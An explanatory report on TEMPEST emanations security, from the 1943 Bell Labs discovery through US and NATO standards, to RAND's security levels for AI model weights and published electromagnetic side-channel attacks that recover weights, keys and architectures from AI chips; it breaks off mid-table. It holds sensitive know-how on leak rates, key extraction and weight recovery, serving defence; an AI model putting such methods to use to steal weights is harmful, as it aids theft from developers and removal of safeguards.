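# TEMPEST emanations security and the protection of AI model weights against states

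## How compromising emanations were discovered and standardised, 1943 to the 1990s

TEMPEST is the cover name that the US National Security Agency (NSA) gave to a weakness of electronic equipment. A machine that processes data also gives off radio waves, stray currents on nearby wires, sound or light, and someone who records these signals can sometimes work out the data. Engineers call such signals compromising emanations. The name TEMPEST, which is not an acronym, now also covers the standards and countermeasures against the problem. Emissions security (EMSEC) is the wider official term for policy on these emanations.

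Intelligence services have listened to emanations for decades, so people planning the defence of AI data centres have turned to the TEMPEST standards to protect model weights, the learned numbers that encode an AI model's abilities. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. A state that stole the weights of a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence, would get the model without paying for the research and computing behind it, and could remove its safeguards or study it for weaknesses. It is hard to judge how much TEMPEST protection adds to guards, staff vetting and network security, partly because the public record of what states have done concerns cipher machines, typewriters and screens.

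### How a computation leaks

A digital circuit switches voltages between levels. Each switch changes the current, which produces a changing magnetic field, and a wire of suitable length then acts as a small transmitting antenna. According to the U.S. Air Force's public manual *Emission Security Countermeasures Reviews* (2001), larger and faster voltage changes produce stronger emissions. Most of this radiation is useless noise, but it becomes compromising when it varies with the data, for example if a pulse appears only when a bit changes from 0 to 1.

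The signal can reach a listener through the air or along metal. A telephone cable, power lead or water pipe near the machine picks up the field like an antenna and carries the signal out of the building. Designers have to treat these conducted signals separately because metal can carry them farther than they would travel through open space.

*Mitigating Compromising Electromagnetic Emanations in TEMPEST-Compliant Equipment Design* (Talîmbă-Mengu, Stănculescu and colleagues, 2025) compares compromising emanations to an unintended communication system with a source, a path and a receiver. The comparison helps explain why ordinary rules on radio interference are not enough to prevent eavesdropping. Those rules limit the strength of emissions, but a weak signal that tracks the data is more useful to an eavesdropper than a strong one that does not.

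Compromising emanations are one kind of side channel, the general term for any physical or timing by-product of a computation that reveals secret data. To use a covert channel, an attacker must first break into the machine and plant software that transmits on purpose, for example by varying the load on a processor in a pattern that a receiver can pick up. The attacker can then choose what to send and how slowly to send it. The same metal wall may stop both kinds of channel.

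### The Bell Labs mixer

The main account of the discovery is NSA's *TEMPEST*, a secret 1972 article that the agency later released with redactions. During the Second World War, the US Army and Navy encrypted teletype messages with the 131-B2, a Bell Telephone mixing device that combined each message with a key. In 1943, a researcher at a Bell laboratory was testing a 131-B2 and noticed that a spike appeared on an oscilloscope in a distant part of the laboratory each time the machine advanced a step. The spikes contained enough information to read the message the machine was encrypting.

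Bell had sold the device as secure, so it had to tell the Army's Signal Corps about the emanations. The Corps's officers doubted that anyone could exploit such tiny signals in the field and asked for proof. Bell put engineers in a building on Varick Street in New York, across the street from a Signal Corps cipher centre and about 80 feet away. The engineers recorded the centre's signals for about an hour, and three or four hours later they had produced about 75% of the plain text it had been processing.

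The Signal Corps then asked for a cure, and within about six months Bell had proposed three:

- shielding, which surrounds the source with metal to contain radio waves and magnetic fields;
- filtering, which blocks unwanted signals on power and signal lines;
- masking, which hides the signal under other electrical noise.

None of these measures was easy to apply. *A History of U.S. Communications Security* (Boak, 1973), a set of lectures for NSA employees, explained that emanations could appear almost anywhere in the radio spectrum, that five copies of the same machine might each radiate differently, and that even a single machine's emanations changed with humidity and wear. A shield or filter therefore had to work against nearly any emanation. A filter on a signal line also had to pass the legitimate cipher signal while stopping the plain text alongside it. Deliberate noise annoyed the authorities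 responsible for television reception and aircraft beacons.

Bell built a modified mixer, the 131-A1, with shielding and filters, but the Signal Corps rejected it. Bell had all but encapsulated the machine to contain the signals, so heat built up inside, maintenance became extremely difficult and operators could not easily reach the controls. The Army would also have had to send its existing mixers back for rebuilding, when it had hoped for a kit it could fit in the field. It instead warned commanders to control a zone about 100 feet in diameter around their communications centres. That zone extended about 50 feet in each direction, less than the distance at which Bell's engineers had just read most of an hour's traffic.

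After the war the staff dispersed, the Army retired or destroyed the files, and the problem was forgotten. The CIA rediscovered it in 1951 while experimenting with the same mixer, and read plain text about a quarter of a mile down the signal line. Filters worked fairly well on the conducted signals. For the radiated ones, NSA's predecessor ordered signals-intelligence sites to control 200 feet in every direction, run at least ten teletypes at once, or get a waiver. NSA later conceded that the 200-foot figure was arbitrary. It was the largest zone most stations could control, though interception from beyond it would have been very hard with the instruments of the time.

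The ten-teletype rule relied on machines running at the same time to mask each other's signals, and a test Boak described gives reason to doubt it. An NSA van full of receivers drove away from a building where dozens of machines were running. At about 600 feet, most of the signals had disappeared into the background, but one automatic typewriter's was still perfectly readable.

Meanwhile, engineers checked the rest of the government's cipher machines and found that every one radiated. The voltage on a rotor machine's power line dipped according to how many rotors were turning. Even ingenious fixes sometimes failed. In one case, engineers rewired teletypewriters so that all the relays fired together, producing one spike per character instead of five. But the spike's height still varied by character, and analysts used it to identify the characters.

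Machines also leaked information through sound, but over shorter distances. A sheet of paper between a keyboard and a microphone was usually enough to spoil a recording, so an eavesdropper generally needed a microphone in the same room or with a direct line of sight. Ordinary soundproofing helped eavesdroppers by removing echoes. A telephone could pick up the sounds if it was bugged or left off the hook. Microphones found in Prague, Budapest, Warsaw and Moscow were probably planted to catch conversation, but they recorded machine sounds well enough to exploit.

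The first big success in suppression came in 1956, when the Naval Research Laboratory cut emissions at the source by running circuits at one or two volts instead of the older 60 or 120. Components whose signals had been theoretically exploitable at half a mile became undetectable beyond 20 feet. Users still resisted because they feared that low voltages would make their links unreliable. NSA let them choose, and almost all installed the new machines without full suppression.

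NSA pushed for fully shielded rooms where a hostile state controlled the surroundings. The US embassy in Moscow already had two in 1964, when the US government discovered more than 40 microphones in the building and a metal grid buried in the ceiling above the State Department's communications area. NSA could report that, in its best judgement, the cipher operations had been safe.

Boak thought that probably very few US installations were under this kind of attack, and that any success an enemy had was fragmentary, expensive and risky. Stealing keys, subverting staff and intercepting unencrypted messages were cheaper. But he expected attackers to turn to emanations as the United States closed those cheaper routes. His argument still holds, and it implies that the value of emanations protection depends on how good the rest of the defence is.

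### Distance against shielding

Engineers measure attenuation, the reduction of a signal, in decibels (dB). Every 10 dB cuts the power tenfold. In free space, received power falls with the square of the distance, so moving a receiver from distance r1 to distance r2 reduces the received power by 20 × log10(r2/r1) dB. Ten times the distance gives 20 dB, a hundredfold cut. A shield that gives 100 dB cuts the power ten-billion-fold. To get the same reduction from distance alone, the receiver would have to be 100,000 times farther away, at 1,000 kilometres instead of 10 metres.

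The historical measures look like this on the same scale:

| Measure | Attenuation | Cut in received power |
|---|---|---|
| Widening a controlled zone from 50 to 200 feet | 12 dB | 16-fold |
| Ten times the distance | 20 dB | 100-fold |
| Low-voltage circuits of 1956 (range cut from half a mile to 20 feet) | about 42 dB | about 17,000-fold |
| Air Force standard for a shielded room | 50 dB | 100,000-fold |
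| Shielding of 100 dB | 100 dB | 10,000,000,000-fold |

The figure for the 1956 circuits is inferred from the ranges Boak gave and assumes free space. At real sites, walls absorb some of the signal, other equipment adds noise, and fields very close to a source fall off faster than the simple rule predicts. Talîmbă-Mengu and colleagues put the edge of that near region at roughly half a metre for a 100 MHz signal and 5 centimetres for 1 GHz. The rule also does not apply to signals on a cable, which is why the CIA could read the mixer from a quarter of a mile away.

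Shielding looks far better on these numbers, and it takes little metal. A sheet attenuates a wave by about 8.69 × t/δ decibels, where t is its thickness and δ, the skin depth, is the distance over which the field in the metal falls to about 37% of its strength. For copper at 100 MHz the skin depth is 6.6 micrometres, so less than a tenth of a millimetre of unbroken copper would provide 100 dB. The difficulty is that people need doors and machines need cooling air and power, and every seam, vent and cable can leak. Bell ran into a small version of this problem in the 1940s.

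### The standards

Much of the 1990s rulebook consists of methods for finding the cheapest combination of distance and suppression. The American standard for equipment is NSTISSAM TEMPEST/1-92, *Compromising Emanations Laboratory Test Requirements, Electromagnetics* (1992), issued by NSTISS, the government's body for the security of national-security telecommunications and information systems. A laboratory measures what a device gives off, and NSA certifies products that comply. *TEMPEST certified equipment or system*, a glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute, defines three levels by how well they contain classified signals, with Level I the highest, Level II moderate and Level III the lowest.

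NATO's counterpart is SDIP-27, which has Levels A, B and C. Level A is the strictest and assumes the listener may be in the next room. Levels B and C assume that the listener is farther away or that the building weakens the signal. The distances usually quoted are about 1, 20 and 100 metres. If free-space loss were all that mattered, a Level B device could radiate 26 dB more than a Level A device, and a Level C device another 14 dB.

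A security officer matches equipment to the site, which the U.S. Air Force manual calls zoning. One test measures how much a building weakens signals, and another measures how far a device's emanations reach. Together, the device and building must keep the emanations inside the "inspectable space", roughly the area that the owner controls well enough to notice an eavesdropper. If that space is too small, the officer can buy certified equipment, at two to five times the ordinary price, or shield a room. The Air Force calls for 50 dB of shielding in such a room, plus 10 dB in reserve for ageing.

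Red/black separation guards against leaks through wiring. Red equipment and lines carry unencrypted classified information, and black ones carry only encrypted or unclassified information. NSTISS's *RED/BLACK Installation Guidance* (1995) covers the layout. Installers keep red and black physically apart so that a black cable does not pick up a red signal and carry it off the site, and they connect the two only through encryption. Optical fibre makes separation much easier because glass does not pick up stray fields, and the Air Force waives several separation distances where the black lines are fibre.

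The specification for shielded rooms, NSA 94-106 of 1994, requires 100 dB of attenuation over most of the radio spectrum up to 10 GHz. A Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility, or SCIF, is a room or building for handling the most sensitive intelligence. In the early 1990s agencies built SCIFs to a directive from the Director of Central Intelligence, who then headed the US intelligence agencies. Intelligence Community Directive 705 (2010) and its technical specifications replaced the earlier rules. The newer rules cover walls, doors, alarms and sound insulation, but leave radio shielding to a government specialist, the Certified TEMPEST Technical Authority, who judges each site, so a SCIF is not necessarily a shielded room.

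Outsiders can read only some of these documents. NSA 94-106, the SCIF rules and the Air Force manual are public. NSA released the red/black guidance, once "for official use only", after an appeal. The equipment test standard was classified Confidential, and its public copy has large gaps. The public copy of NSTISS's *TEMPEST Countermeasures* (1993), the instruction on protecting facilities, also has large gaps, although readers recovered some of the deleted words by looking through the censor's crayon. NATO's emission limits remain controlled. A private company can order a room with 100 dB of shielding from a published specification, but it cannot test a server against the official limits without a government's help.

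### Van Eck's television set and the 1994 reversal

In 1985 Wim van Eck, who worked at the laboratories of the Dutch post and telephone company, showed in *Electromagnetic Radiation from Video Display Units* that a domestic television could pick up the picture on a computer screen. Until the mid-1980s, most people outside government who had heard of compromising emanations assumed that only professionals with very sophisticated receivers could exploit them. The computer screens of the day drew their picture line by line, as a television does, and amplified the video signal to several hundred volts, so their emissions closely resembled a television broadcast. The emissions lacked only the timing pulses that hold a picture still, which van Eck supplied from an adjustable oscillator and a frequency divider costing about $15.

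The team could read screens in plastic cases from their emissions at about 50 metres, and screens in metal cases at about 10. Van Eck estimated that a better antenna and a well-chosen frequency would extend those distances to around 1 kilometre and 200 metres. Every screen the laboratory measured complied with the proposed international limits on interference. In February 1985 the team repeated the interception in London for the BBC. They worked in daylight from a van with a 10-metre mast, and none of the many people who watched asked what they were doing.

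Van Eck's paper also weakened the idea that a terminal is protected by having many others around it. Two terminals of the same model radiate most strongly at different frequencies, so an eavesdropper can tune to one and ignore the rest of the room. Van Eck did not show that every kind of data leaks as readily. Screens are especially easy targets because they send out the same picture dozens of times a second in a format that any television can display.

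*DOD Tempest Protection* (1986), a GAO report by the US Congress's auditors, cited estimates that the Defense Department alone was spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year on TEMPEST protection. The military services sometimes bought countermeasures without checking whether they needed any. In other cases, they and their contractors processed classified information without any TEMPEST evaluation.

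After the Cold War, the Secretary of Defense and the Director of Central Intelligence convened a commission in 1993 to make government security simpler and more cost-effective. The Joint Security Commission (1994) cited a review, prompted by the CIA's inspector general in 1991, which suggested that the government had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on TEMPEST "protecting a vulnerability that had a very low probability of exploitation". One aerospace company's renovation bill had risen from $1.5 million to $3 million so that two American programmes could not pick up each other's emanations.

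Those who favoured cutting back argued that such an attack takes expertise, proximity to the target and a long time, and that a foreign government was unlikely to risk it on ground it did not control. The commissioners recommended that agencies stop using TEMPEST countermeasures inside the United States unless they had specific evidence of a threat and the approval of the head of the department or agency. They wanted the programme to continue overseas. Some agencies opposed the domestic cuts, arguing that the precautions deterred attempts and that better technology would make the threat worse.

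The commissioners were probably right about the waste. Their confidence about the threat is harder to fully share, because a passive receiver leaves no trace on the machine it listens to, so known cases would be lacking whether or not such eavesdropping took place. Markus Kuhn, a Cambridge computer scientist, noted in *Eavesdropping attacks on computer displays* that there are few published examples of anyone gaining a practical benefit from compromising emanations, and a commonly quoted one is the tapping of field telephones in the First World War. The commissioners' reasoning also depends on the target's value. An intelligence service that would not park a van outside a defence contractor for a few memos might do so for something more valuable.

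US practice still treats overseas and domestic sites differently. Under a Defense Department checklist from June 2026, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *TEMPEST Countermeasures* (2026), inspectors are to consider TEMPEST at every overseas site but only at selected sites in the continental United States.

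## RAND's 2024 report: where emanations enter the security levels for model weights

A frontier model is a far more valuable target than the contractors' files that the commissioners of 1994 had in mind. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), published by the American policy research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone with a stolen copy could run it for less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. The report covers ways to steal weights that range from phishing to armed raids, and TEMPEST is a small part of it.

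The team interviewed about 30 people from government, security companies and frontier AI companies. They sorted attackers into five classes by resources and listed 38 attack vectors, or routes to the weights. The experts estimated how likely each class was to succeed by each route. The team defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each class of attacker, and proposed measures for each level.

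States are the main attackers in the top two classes. SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading intelligence services. Each of these operations has up to about 100 specialists, a year of work and a budget of $10 million, and the most capable countries can run more than 100 a year. SL5 should plausibly stop most of those countries' top-priority operations, which might have 1,000 specialists, several years and $1 billion.

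### How side channels scored

The experts estimated the chance that side-channel attacks, a vector that includes TEMPEST, would succeed against an average technology company with only SL1 precautions. They put it at up to 20% (a score of 1) for the three weaker classes of attacker, 20–40% (a 2) for a standard state operation and 40–60% (a 3) for a top-priority one. An attack counts as a success if it moves the attacker closer to the weights, even if other steps remain.

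| Attack vector | Standard state operation | Top-priority state operation |
|---|---|---|
| Side channels, including TEMPEST | 2 | 3 |
| Digital access to air-gapped networks | 2 | 4 |
| Armed break-in | 2 | 4 |
| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 4 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 4 | 5 |
| Tampering with services and equipment the company uses | 5 | 5 |

For a top-priority operation, 29 of the 38 vectors score higher than side channels. Only a military takeover and a deliberate backdoor in the products or algorithms that control access score lower. A state trying to get into an ordinary company would rarely start by intercepting emanations. The ranking is less informative about a company that has already closed the easier routes, which is where Boak expected emanations to matter.

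The scores are also rough averages, and Nevo and colleagues named side channels as one of the two vectors on which opinions differed most, along with access to a large stock of software flaws that nobody else knows about. Experts agreed much more about weak attackers than about states. Many of the national-security experts told the team that the vast majority of the major state operations they knew of had never become public, so people with different access to secrets were bound to give different answers. The estimates also include the attacker's willingness to act, so a low score might reflect reluctance more than inability.

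The scores also don't isolate TEMPEST, because the vector includes side channels that need no antenna, such as traces that one customer's program leaves in cloud server memory shared with another customer's program. A score for TEMPEST alone could be lower than the vector's, but not higher.

The team generally placed a security measure at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the attack vector it counters. Measures against emanations therefore first appear at SL4.

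### Why a whole model is hard to leak

A decryption key is tiny, and an attacker who steals one through a side channel may be able to open an encrypted copy of the weights. According to Nevo and colleagues, many people consider it infeasible to leak the full weights this way, because weights are huge and side channels are slow.

Take a model with a trillion weights. The team advised defenders to count 4 bits per weight, even if the model runs at higher precision, because a copy rounded to 4 bits still works reasonably well. That makes 4 trillion bits, or 500 gigabytes. Now suppose that a side channel leaks 5 kilobits per second. The figure comes from MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on how inspectors could stop a country from smuggling data out of a monitored data centre.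 It is a leak that a defender might tolerate, and nobody measured it coming off a chip. At that rate:

- the whole model takes 800 million seconds, or about 25 years;
- a 256-bit key takes about a twentieth of a second.

A thief may not need all of a model's weights, which weakens the premise about size. Many models send each piece of text through only some of their weights, and Nevo and colleagues warned that even a quarter of the weights might give a thief dangerous capabilities. They expected people to find further ways to reduce the size, so they suggested treating the effective size as at most a tenth of the size in memory. For a model that takes up 500 gigabytes in memory, this assumption cuts the estimated theft time to about 2.5 years.

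Whether 2.5 years is too long depends on what the thief wants. A country that hopes to keep up with the frontier would get an outdated model. Nevo worried more about someone using a model to do something terrible, and for that purpose it hardly matters if the model is outdated.

A shorter theft is also harder to catch. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) uses a simple model of network theft in which the risk of detection is the same every day. The same reasoning applies to a hidden receiver. If guards had a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding it each day, the thief would have about one chance in 10,000 of completing a 25-year theft, but a 40% chance of completing a 2.5-year one.

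How slow a side channel is depends on whether anyone has designed the signal. The Shannon–Hartley theorem, a result from information theory, gives the most data that a noisy channel can carry:

C = B × log2(1 + S/N)

Here C is the rate in bits per second, B is the width of the frequency band in hertz, and S/N is the ratio of signal power to noise power. In a band 1 GHz wide, a signal 62 dB weaker than the noise could still carry about 1 kilobit per second. A sender can only get near that limit by encoding the data to suit the channel. Nobody encodes a chip's accidental emissions, so a listener should get far less. But a chip uses the same weights over and over as it generates text, so a listener can average many recordings to reduce the noise.

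An attacker who has planted software or hardware inside the machine can encode the data and send it out through a covert channel. MIRI collected several demonstrations of these channels. The times below are how long each would take to send the same trillion-weight model at its demonstrated speed.

| Channel | Rate | Whole model | A tenth of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software varies a processor's power use; the receiver is on the power line | 1 kilobit/s | 127 years | 13 years |
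| Illustrative leak | 5 kilobits/s | 25 years | 2.5 years |
| Memory chips transmit by radio through 15 cm of concrete | 100 kilobits/s | 15 months | 46 days |
| Purpose-built ultrasonic devices transmit through 6 cm of steel | 17 megabits/s | 2.7 days | 6 hours |

The claim that side channels are too slow is fairly sound for accidental emissions but weak for planted transmitters. RAND lists covert channels under access to air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection, and scores that vector 4 for a top-priority operation. A shielded room would block the radio transmitter's signal but not the ultrasonic signal, which travels through metal.

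### Limits on output

Nevo and colleagues also used the size of the weights as a defence on ordinary network connections. At SL3, one option lets researchers run their own code on the weights as long as the total output stays below, for example, 1% of the weights' size per year. At SL4, hardware such as a deliberately slow cable limits all data leaving the protected area to a suggested 5% of the weights' size per year. Some experts thought such limits were extremely useful and cheap, while others called them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

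Anthropic has since adopted a version of the idea, for the same reason RAND's team gave. Its *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes preliminary limits on the rate of outbound traffic from the systems that hold the company's weights.

The SL4 cap can be used to judge how serious a leak is. For the 500-gigabyte model, the cap of 5% per year is 25 gigabytes, or an average of about 6.3 kilobits per second. A side channel leaking 5 kilobits per second would carry out slightly less than SL4 allows through authorized routes, but nobody would be monitoring it.

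Under SL5, no more than 50 gigabytes may leave a completely isolated network each month, including data on discs and paper. At that rate, a whole 500-gigabyte model could leave in ten months, so protecting the weights depends heavily on the people who must review and approve each transfer.

### Stealing the key

Rate limits do almost nothing to protect a key. If a defender cut the leak from 5 kilobits to 1 bit per second, leaking the whole model would take about 127,000 years, but a 256-bit key would still leak in a little over four minutes. These figures support RAND's choice of key theft as its main example of how a side channel could endanger weights.

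Nevo explained how a key can leak in a podcast interview, *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). RSA, a widely used type of encryption, decrypts a message by raising a number to a secret power. An efficient way to do this is to go through the binary digits of the secret power, squaring at each digit and also multiplying if the digit is 1. To raise m to the power of 13, which is 1101 in binary, a computer would:

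1. start with m for the first 1;
2. square and multiply for the second 1, giving m³;
3. only square for the 0, giving m⁶;
4. square and multiply for the last 1, giving m¹³.

Squaring and multiplying use different amounts of electricity, so someone who records the power use can read off the digits. Nevo said that this attack could break the encryption within minutes and that people had known about it for well over a decade.

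Programmers can make the pattern harder to read by handling several digits at once, but Genkin, Pachmanov and colleagues defeated that kind of software too in *Stealing Keys from PCs using a Radio* (2015). With an antenna about half a metre away, they extracted keys in a few seconds from laptops running GnuPG, a common encryption program. Their receiver covered a band less than 100 kHz wide, although the processors ran at several gigahertz. That was enough because arithmetic on very large numbers takes many processor cycles, and the attackers did not need to follow each one.

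A year later, the same researchers took a key within seconds, through a wall, from a computer in the next room (Genkin, Pachmanov and colleagues, *ECDH Key-Extraction via Low-Bandwidth Electromagnetic Attacks on PCs*, 2016). It was the first physical side-channel attack on a PC running elliptic-curve encryption, a newer alternative to RSA. Nevo and colleagues used it to show how cheap such attacks had become, putting the equipment cost at $3,000.

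These experiments are about ten years old and show what was possible against general-purpose software on a single PC. A data centre is a harder target because many machines run side by side, strangers cannot easily put an antenna in the next room, and a company may keep its keys in dedicated hardware. Systems also usually encrypt large files with a different kind of cipher from the kind Genkin's team attacked, though the kind they attacked sometimes protects the file's key.

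A bigger difficulty for the attacker is that a key is useless without the file it opens. Encryption does not make a file noticeably smaller, so the encrypted weights would take the same 25 years to leak at 5 kilobits per second. The attacker would have to get them some other way, perhaps by tapping a cable between two sites, stealing a backup or bribing an employee. RAND's scores suggest that a determined state could do this at an ordinary company, since wiretaps and the discovery of less secure copies both score 5 for top-priority operations.

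A stolen key is therefore most useful against a company that relies on encryption and guards its encrypted copies less carefully. Changing the key later would not protect a copy the thief already has. Which key the thief gets also matters, because a cable between two sites normally has its own short-lived keys, separate from the one that protects the stored file. A stolen key loses most of its value if the company keeps all copies of the weights, encrypted or not, in a few well-guarded places, as RAND's team recommended.

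A side channel could also reveal a password or key that lets the attacker log in. Nevo's example was malware on an employee's own phone that picks up the sound of typing on a nearby work computer and uses it to work out the password. The attacker would then not need an encrypted file, but would have to copy the weights over the network, past the output limits and the people monitoring it.

A model's architecture, like a key, is much smaller than the model's weights, and RAND's team thought it harder to protect than the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) has since extended the RAND framework to the ideas behind AI models. A researcher's screen can show such an idea in full, and in 1985 van Eck used emanations to read screens from a van.

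### What SL4 and SL5 require

At SL4, Nevo and colleagues asked for protection against only "the simplest of TEMPEST attacks". Their examples are all about where the machines stand. Devices that store or use the weights should not:

- share a room with untrusted devices;
- be visible through a window;
- stand near a thin wall with an untrusted space on the other side.

A company that rents cloud computers would need at least a separate room for its hardware. The SL4 measures also ban phones and laptops near the machines and require removing cameras, speakers, Wi-Fi parts and antennas where possible, which makes covert channels harder to set up. They include no attenuation figure and do not call for shielding or power-line filters. The rule about thin walls would make an attack like the one in 2016 harder, but it would not have stopped Bell's engineers, who were across the street.

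For keys, SL4 relies mostly on confidential computing, in which a protected part of the processor handles data that other software cannot read. The processor generates the key there and never releases it, and only audited code can use it. This stops malicious software from reading the key, but the circuits still draw current and radiate when they use it. RAND's team recognised this problem and required the protected area to resist physical attacks, but noted that the versions available for AI chips in 2024 did not resist them.

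SL5 adds three measures that bear on side channels. Two of them make it harder for a remote user to learn something from the timing or content of the model's replies. Special hardware must add noise and time delays to any outside connections a system still has, and the time the model takes to run must not depend on the values of its weights. Neither measure weakens the radio waves, sound or stray currents that leave the building.

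The third measure is protection equivalent to what the US government requires for top-secret intelligence. The SL4 text describes full TEMPEST protection as a solution like a SCIF and refers to SL5 for the details, but SL5 has no separate TEMPEST requirement. It refers to the SCIF construction rules, under which a government specialist judges what radio shielding each site needs.

RAND's team told companies to consult the government for the full specifications, but said the companies did not need government accreditation. A company could follow the public construction rules, never have a specialist assess the site, and end up with strong walls, good alarms and no radio shielding. The team did not intend the levels as a standard, and thought nobody could reach SL5 in 2024. A separate body, the SL5 Task Force, took on turning SL5 into requirements and published a draft standard in 2026.

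## What has been recovered from AI chips through electromagnetic leakage

Laboratory attacks on AI chips have been far slower than MIRI's illustrative leak of 5 kilobits per second. Researchers have recovered about 9,600 weights from a small circuit board with a probe held at the chip, and have identified a single weight from a desktop graphics card a metre away. They have had more success recovering a model's architecture (the number, type and size of its layers), which they have done through walls.

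### How emissions reveal a weight

A neural network multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the results. The chip keeps the running total in a register, a small store inside the processor. Overwriting the register draws more current when more of its bits change, so an attacker who knows the inputs can test guesses about a weight.

Suppose the register starts at zero and the weight is either 4 or 5. An input of 3 gives a total of 12 or 15, which are 1100 and 1111 in binary, so a weight of 4 flips two bits and a weight of 5 flips four. An input of 13 gives 52 or 65, which are 110100 and 1000001, so a weight of 4 flips three bits and a weight of 5 flips two. Over many inputs, each possible weight would produce a different pattern of stronger and weaker emissions. The attacker makes many recordings of the chip's emissions, called traces, and keeps the guess whose pattern fits them best.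 An 8-bit weight has only 256 possible values, and the attacker can often attack the weights one at a time.

A single trace is mostly noise, but an attacker can add up many traces of the same computation. Over N traces, the signal grows N times while random noise grows only √N times, so the signal-to-noise ratio improves by a factor of √N in amplitude, or N in power. For every 10 dB of attenuation, the attacker therefore needs ten times as many traces. If the model is in constant use, the attacker can keep adding traces for as long as time allows, provided the traces can be aligned and the inputs are known.

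### Early attacks on small chips

This line of research began with CSI NN, a 2019 attack that Batina, Bhasin and colleagues later summarised in *SCA Strikes Back*. They fed known random inputs to a neural network on a simple device and recovered its architecture and weights. The device's processor performed one operation at a time, at well under 100 MHz.

GPUs, the processors that run most AI models, are harder targets because they run many calculations at once, on a schedule that can vary from run to run. In *BarraCUDA* (2023), Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues extracted weights from two Nvidia Jetson boards, small computers for products such as cameras and drones. From the Jetson Nano they recovered 9,564 parameters at 16-bit precision, in the first two layers of an image-recognition network. Recording took ten days and about 15 million traces, according to *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*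 (2026), a survey of such attacks. The recovery rate was roughly 0.2 bits per second, although the team expected that attacking further layers would not require more traces. From the newer Orin Nano they recovered 316 weights at 8-bit precision after a day of recording.

The BarraCUDA attackers worked under very favorable conditions. They already knew the architecture, and they could open the device and place the probe where the leakage was strongest.

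The TPUXtract attack on Google's Edge TPU, a small AI accelerator, targeted a model's hyperparameters, the settings that make up its architecture, rather than its weights (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025). *No TPU Left Behind* (2025) has since proposed side-channel protection that could be retrofitted to the same chip.

### The 2026 attack on tensor cores

BarraCUDA worked against a GPU's general-purpose cores, but large language models do much of their arithmetic on tensor cores, which multiply whole blocks of numbers. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) was the first to recover weights from tensor cores, again on an Orin Nano. The board suits an attacker because its silicon is exposed, so the probe can sit directly above the circuits that do the arithmetic.

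Kraken attacked an image network with only two layers. It recovered all 288 weights of the first layer, at 8-bit precision, and did not attack the second. A GPU runs its threads of calculation in groups of 32. BarraCUDA predicted the power use of one thread and treated the others as noise, whereas Kraken added up the predictions for all the threads in a group that used the same weight. Kraken gives the average number of traces needed as 300,000 in one sentence and 100,000 in another, while BarraCUDA needed millions. When Kraken combined three moments at which the chip used the same weight, it recovered one weight from about 10,000 traces.

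Each result in a register depended on four weights, so the team would have had to guess all four together. They avoided this by setting three of the four inputs to zero. This method doesn't work on a language model, because the model turns each piece of text into a fixed list of numbers before the first layer, and an attacker can't choose those numbers freely.

The team also tested a language model from farther away, running Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion weights, on an RTX 4090 desktop graphics card. They placed an antenna 25 cm from the chip, then 100 cm away with glass in between. At 100 cm they recorded 2 million traces and tried to identify one 16-bit weight in each of three matrices in the first layer. They assumed that the attacker already knew the seven weights before it, which left 5,106 candidates. The correct value ranked first for one weight, fifth for another and twelfth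 for the third. Without the seven known weights, the attacker would face up to 2⁴⁴ combinations, or about 18 trillion, for each weight.

Horvath and colleagues called the distant attack a proof of concept that is not yet practical. They thought extracting a full model remained difficult even at close range, largely because of the computation needed to recover each weight. A more realistic target is a public model that a company has adapted with LoRA, a technique that trains only a small set of weights. A thief who has the public model needs to extract only that set. If a frontier company keeps its whole model secret, the thief has to extract all of it.

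### Architecture and text

Kraken also found that the card's memory radiates much more strongly than its processor core. Memory traffic changes from layer to layer, so a distant listener can tell which kind of layer is running even when noise hides the weights' values.

*Peering Inside the Black-Box* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, February 2026) presents an attack that uses this signal to reconstruct model architectures. In tests on five consumer graphics cards and 260 models it had not seen, the attack labelled layers with 97.6% accuracy and estimated their settings with 94.0% accuracy. The antenna was usually 1 metre away. In tests on one card, the figures were about 87% and 82% at 5 metres, and layer accuracy fell to 42% at 7 metres. A concrete wall made little difference. A preliminary test with a dish antenna worked from more than 10 metres. The receiver fitted in a backpack and needed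 0.12 seconds of signal on average.

Companies treat the architecture of a frontier model as a secret, so leaking it is a real loss, even though the architecture alone doesn't give the thief a working model. Of the reasons to worry about an antenna outside the room, this one has the best support in published experiments.

The text a model processes can also leak, at least at close range. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on a small Llama model running on a Raspberry Pi 5, a hobbyist computer, using a probe against the underside of the board. The attack identified, with 97.2% accuracy, which of 50 sensitive words the model was producing. For words outside the attack's training set, the correct word was among the top 100 of about 128,000 candidates in 67% of cases. The attack also recovered the general meaning of users'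 prompts. It must first be trained on a second device running the same model, so it is suited to spying on a model's users but does not help an attacker steal a model they don't already have.

### From a board to a data centre

None of these teams tested a server accelerator, let alone a hall full of them, so any conclusion about data centres is an extrapolation. *SoK*, a review of the field by Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, found that physical attacks on neural networks depend heavily on the platform, so attacks in a data centre could be easier or harder than these results suggest.

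One difference between the Jetson chips and data-centre GPUs is size. A GPU divides its work among units called streaming multiprocessors. The Jetson Nano has one, the Orin Nano has eight, and Nvidia's H100 server chip has 132. BarraCUDA predicts that the attack would extend to data-centre GPUs at a higher cost, with several probes covering the chip. But an attacker would have to place those probes under the cooling equipment of a running server without overheating it. An intruder or bribed technician who could do that would probably have easier ways to copy the weights.

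An antenna outside the wall avoids that problem but receives a much weaker signal. The table below applies the averaging rule to the test at 1 metre in Kraken. It assumes free space, random noise and a chip that repeats the computation 100 times a second. The only measured figure is the 2 million traces at 1 metre.

| Position of the antenna | Extra attenuation | Traces needed | Recording time |
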